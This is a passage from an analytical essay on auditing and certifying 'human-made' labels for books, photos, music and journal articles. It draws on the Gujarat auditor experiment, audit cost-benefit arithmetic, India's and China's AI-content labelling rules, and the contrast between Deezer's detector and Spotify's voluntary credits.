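Product safety seems a good area for comparing the two systems, because European law lets manufacturers of many electrical goods declare their own products safe. Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023) reports that in 2022 the TIC Council tested whether such goods met the basic safety rules. Intertek (2023) concluded that the market was full of unsafe or otherwise non-compliant self-declared products and that their numbers seemed to be rising.

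The TIC Council is the trade association of testing companies, and Nemko and Intertek both sell testing, so all three would gain if the law required outside tests. A high failure rate among self-declared goods also doesn't show how many certified goods would fail. Independent comparisons are hard to find. The Energy Star results are better evidence, though they concern electricity use rather than safety. In those results, outside certification seems to have cut some appliances' failure rate by more than half.

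The best evidence on auditors comes from Gujarat in India, where factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to try a different arrangement on about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. It had four parts:

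- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the colleges' more closely earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, the share of audits with such false reports fell by 80%, to about 6%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. The factories then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

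The old audits were a poor substitute for an inspection partly because they were so cheap. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost some auditors 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors probably never took the measurements. Under the new system, auditors received 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the old price. Proudly Human's $99 fee raises a similar question about whether it covers a proper check.

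Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, but they argue that the changes depended on one another. A factory can bribe an auditor it didn't choose if nobody checks the readings, and checking the readings does little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to win work.

Publishers could copy the arrangement by paying into a common fund, which would assign a reviewer to each title and have a second reviewer repeat one audit in five. If an audit costs $500, the repeat audits would add $100 a title. They would be a weaker check than in Gujarat, though, because two reviewers who read the same faked drafts may both believe them, while two engineers who sample the same chimney get independent readings.

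### When is an audit worth its cost?

A false label is profitable only if the gain exceeds the loss from being exposed multiplied by the chance of exposure. Self-declaration therefore does worst where buyers pay a large premium for the label, lies are hard to discover, and sellers are anonymous or sell only once. The eBay card market came close to meeting all three conditions.

A market where declarations fail doesn't always need audits, because audits can fail too. An auditor needs evidence to inspect and no reason to please the producer. False labels also have to do enough harm to justify the expense. Let s be the share of labels that would be false without an audit, d the share of those that the audit catches, h the harm done by one false label and c the cost of one audit. Auditing every work is worth it if

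s × d × h > c.

A reader who would pay $12 for a human novel and $4 for a chatbot's loses $8 by paying $12 for a falsely labelled book. If 1,000 such readers buy it, they lose $8,000. A $500 audit that catches 80% of false labels is then worth its cost if more than about 8% of labels would otherwise be false. For a book that sells 10,000 copies the threshold is 0.8%, and for one that sells 100 copies it is 78%. Auditing makes sense for likely bestsellers but hardly ever for books that sell a few dozen copies.

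The thresholds would be lower if audits also deterred dishonest applicants. They would be higher if the harm were smaller, as Abel and Johnson's experiment suggests it may be. The formula also leaves out what honest authors lose when they fail the audit or don't want to show anyone their drafts.

### Auditing one label in twenty

It is cheaper to accept every declaration and audit a random sample. If a scheme audits 5% of works and its audits catch 80% of false labels, a liar has a 4% chance of being caught, so the loss from being caught must exceed 25 times the gain to make lying unprofitable. At $500 an audit, this costs $25 per registered work. The Authors Guild's $10 fee leaves about $8 after the identity check, which would pay for audits of 1.6% of titles. The loss would then have to exceed 78 times the gain.

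Some producers could bear a loss of 25 times the gain, and others couldn't:

- **A publisher** with more than 25 labelled titles, each earning about the same premium, would lose more than 25 times the gain if one false title cost it the label on the whole list for a year.
- **An established novelist** who gains $150 from a false seal would need to risk $3,750, which is less than many book contracts are worth.
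- **A university researcher** can lose a published paper, a grant or a job.
- **A self-published author** earning $2,000 a year would have to risk almost two years' income for the same $150 gain, and may be able to avoid the loss by changing pen names.

A scheme could ask authors for a $3,750 deposit and return it when they leave, but few honest beginners could spare the money. If the scheme checks identities, as the Guild's does, it can at least ban an offender under every pen name, but that helps only if the offender loses something by being banned.

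The larger the penalty, the more a mistaken finding hurts. If 100 of 10,000 registered books had false labels, a 5% sample would include about 495 honest authors. If auditors wrongly failed 2% of them, about ten would face a penalty meant for liars. A scheme should therefore only withdraw the seal when an author can't produce drafts, for example because a laptop broke, and should require proof of lying before it imposes the heavy penalty.

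Auditing suspicious books first catches more false labels for the same money. Suppose a detector flags 80 of the 100 false labels and 22 of the 9,900 honest ones, and only those 102 books are audited. The audits would cost $51,000, or about $5 per labeled book, instead of $250,000. If they still caught 80% of the false labels they examined, a liar would have a 64% chance of exposure, and a loss of 1.6 times the gain from lying would be enough to deter them.

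Authors who disguise a chatbot's text with a good rewriting tool would mostly escape the detector. Auditing another 1% of books at random would add about $5 to the cost per book, but these authors would still have only a 0.8% chance of exposure, so only a loss more than 125 times the gain would deter them. Random audits also don't imply an accusation, because a lottery picks the authors. John Degen could register without showing his drafts, and would lose the seal only if the lottery picked him.

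### India makes platforms check declarations

India uses a different mixture, in which software checks every declaration. Since 20 February 2026, the largest social media platforms must ask users, before publishing an upload, whether it is synthetic. They must then check the answer using "reasonable and appropriate" technical measures, and prominently label the upload if either the answer or the check shows it is synthetic, according to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*. The duty applies to platforms with more than 5 million registered users in India, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*.

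The rules cover pictures, sound and video that people could mistake for real people or events. They don't cover text, routine editing such as colour correction, or good-faith teaching materials, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026). They therefore exclude AI-written novels and, presumably, obviously fantastical AI paintings.

Checking everything superficially can deter more than checking a few things thoroughly. In Indicator's 2025 test, platforms correctly labelled about 30% of AI-made posts. If software caught the same share of false answers, a liar would face a 30% chance of exposure rather than 4%. The loss from being caught would then have to exceed only 3.3 times the gain from lying, and suspending the user's account might well be enough. Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed Rules for AI Generated Content Amid Deepfake Concerns*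 pointed out that the draft rules of October 2025 set no penalty for users who answered falsely. The final rules require platforms to act against users who break them, which can include closing their accounts.

The rules also give platforms that profit from AI content a reason to check. A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic content through fails its legal duty of care and may lose its protection from liability for what users post. Nishith Desai Associates note that the rules don't define "knowingly", and warn that cautious platforms may label too much.

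If a platform receives a million genuine pictures a day and its software wrongly flags 1% of them, it will label 10,000 honest photographers' pictures synthetic every day. Viewers who often see such mistakes may start to ignore the labels. In August, *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) reported an official statement that listed the labelling duty among the government's measures and named two detection tools, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak. Figures on how many false declarations the platforms have caught are hard to find.

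### China's labels show the strength of the evidence

Under China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, the wording of a label depends on the evidence of AI use. If a file's hidden data identifies it as AI-made, the platform must tell viewers that it is AI-generated. If the file has no such data but the user declares AI use, the platform says that the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither data nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

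The "suspected" label is fairer to an honest photographer because it leaves room for a mistake. The system also gives viewers some idea of who checked, which most "human-made" seals don't. Oddly, a user's admission of AI use gets only a "may be" label, although it is usually strong evidence because people have little reason to declare AI use falsely. Viewers scrolling quickly are also unlikely to notice the difference in wording.

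Neither country offers a label for human-made work. In both systems, a video goes unlabelled when the user denies or doesn't mention AI use and the software finds no sign of it. A missing label is better evidence of human authorship there than on a platform that doesn't check for AI, but it is much weaker evidence than a certificate.

### Deezer listens and Spotify asks

Deezer runs a detector on uploaded music and in June 2025 began tagging albums that contain AI-generated tracks. It also keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations. Spotify, by contrast, announced in September 2025 that it would let artists and labels declare through their distributors whether AI contributed to a song's vocals, instruments or production, and would show this in the credits. It said that declaring AI use wouldn't reduce a song's visibility.

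Deezer's method suits the uploads it receives. In November 2025 it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, roughly a third of all uploads. It said that up to 70% of the plays of these tracks were fraudulent, meaning that people used software to play them and collect royalties. People committing this fraud won't volunteer an AI credit. Because so many uploads are AI-made, most flags will be right. If the detector caught 99.8% of the AI tracks and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the other 97,000 or so, Deezer would tag about 49,900 tracks correctly each day and about 190 wrongly. The true error rates may be higher.

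A detector built to find completely generated songs is little use when a singer writes and performs a song over an AI drum track. Only the people in the studio can easily describe that kind of AI use, so Spotify's credits could give listeners information that Deezer's tag can't. Spotify doesn't penalise disclosure, so artists who are honest about using AI have less to fear, though listeners may still mind. But because the credits are voluntary, a missing one proves very little about whether AI was used.

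The two methods would work better together. A service could run a detector on every song, compare the result with the credits, and ask the distributor for the separate studio recordings when the two conflict. It would then need human reviewers for only a small share of songs, and a distributor that kept passing on false credits would risk losing its business.

### Five kinds of work

The same conditions give different answers for different kinds of work.

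| Work | Gain from a false label | What the producer could lose | Best evidence | Arrangement that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-published novel | Small for most books, large for a few | Little, under a pen name | Drafts, interview | Declaration with an identity check, plus some audits |
| Publisher's list | Adds up over many titles | The label on every title | Editors' emails and drafts | Audits of a random sample |
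| Stock photo | Small for each photo, but a seller may have thousands | An account and its earnings | Original camera file | Automatic check of every upload |
| Streamed song | Small, except for hits and organised fraud | An account, or a distributor's business | The audio, studio recordings | Detector on every song, plus credits |
| Journal article | Time saved, and perhaps an easier review | A paper, a reputation, a job | Version history, co-authors | Itemised declaration, plus random audits |

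Stock photos are probably the easiest case for audited certification. A picture library can require the original camera file with every upload labelled as a real photograph, and software can compare the two for almost nothing. A person could check the few that don't match. Some sellers will forge camera files, but a seller with 5,000 pictures in the library risks losing all of them over a single fake. Older pictures without originals would have to stay unlabelled.

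Most streamed songs earn too little to justify individual audits. At around $4 per thousand plays, a song needs about 125,000 plays to earn the $500 that an audit might cost. Audits are worth paying for only for songs that earn a great deal, such as those entering a chart or competing for a prize that bars AI.

Human audits are best suited to a publisher's list, because the publisher has a lot to lose and can spread the cost over many titles. The main risk is that the publisher chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. A trade association could remove much of that risk by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors.

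**Journal articles** also suit random audits, because their authors are identifiable and have careers to protect. Wolfrath and colleagues' count implies that *JAMA Network Open* publishes about 2,200 research articles a year. Auditing 5% of them would mean about 110 audits. At $500 each, they would cost $55,000, or $25 per article published. If hiding AI use saved an author $2,000 worth of time and carried a 4% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to be worth $50,000 to offset the gain. Losing a job could cost that much, but a quiet correction wouldn't, so the journal would have to be willing to retract papers over undeclared use. It would also have to ask authors clear questions about AI use first.

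Self-published novels are the hardest case for audited certification. Most earn too little to pay for an audit, yet their authors have the least to lose from a false label and the greatest need to convince buyers. A scheme could ask authors to register, keep their drafts and accept a small chance of an audit. It could then require a full audit once a book has earned, say, $10,000, when a 5% premium would cover a $500 fee. Until then, the seal should say "declared by the author" so that buyers don't mistake it for audited certification.
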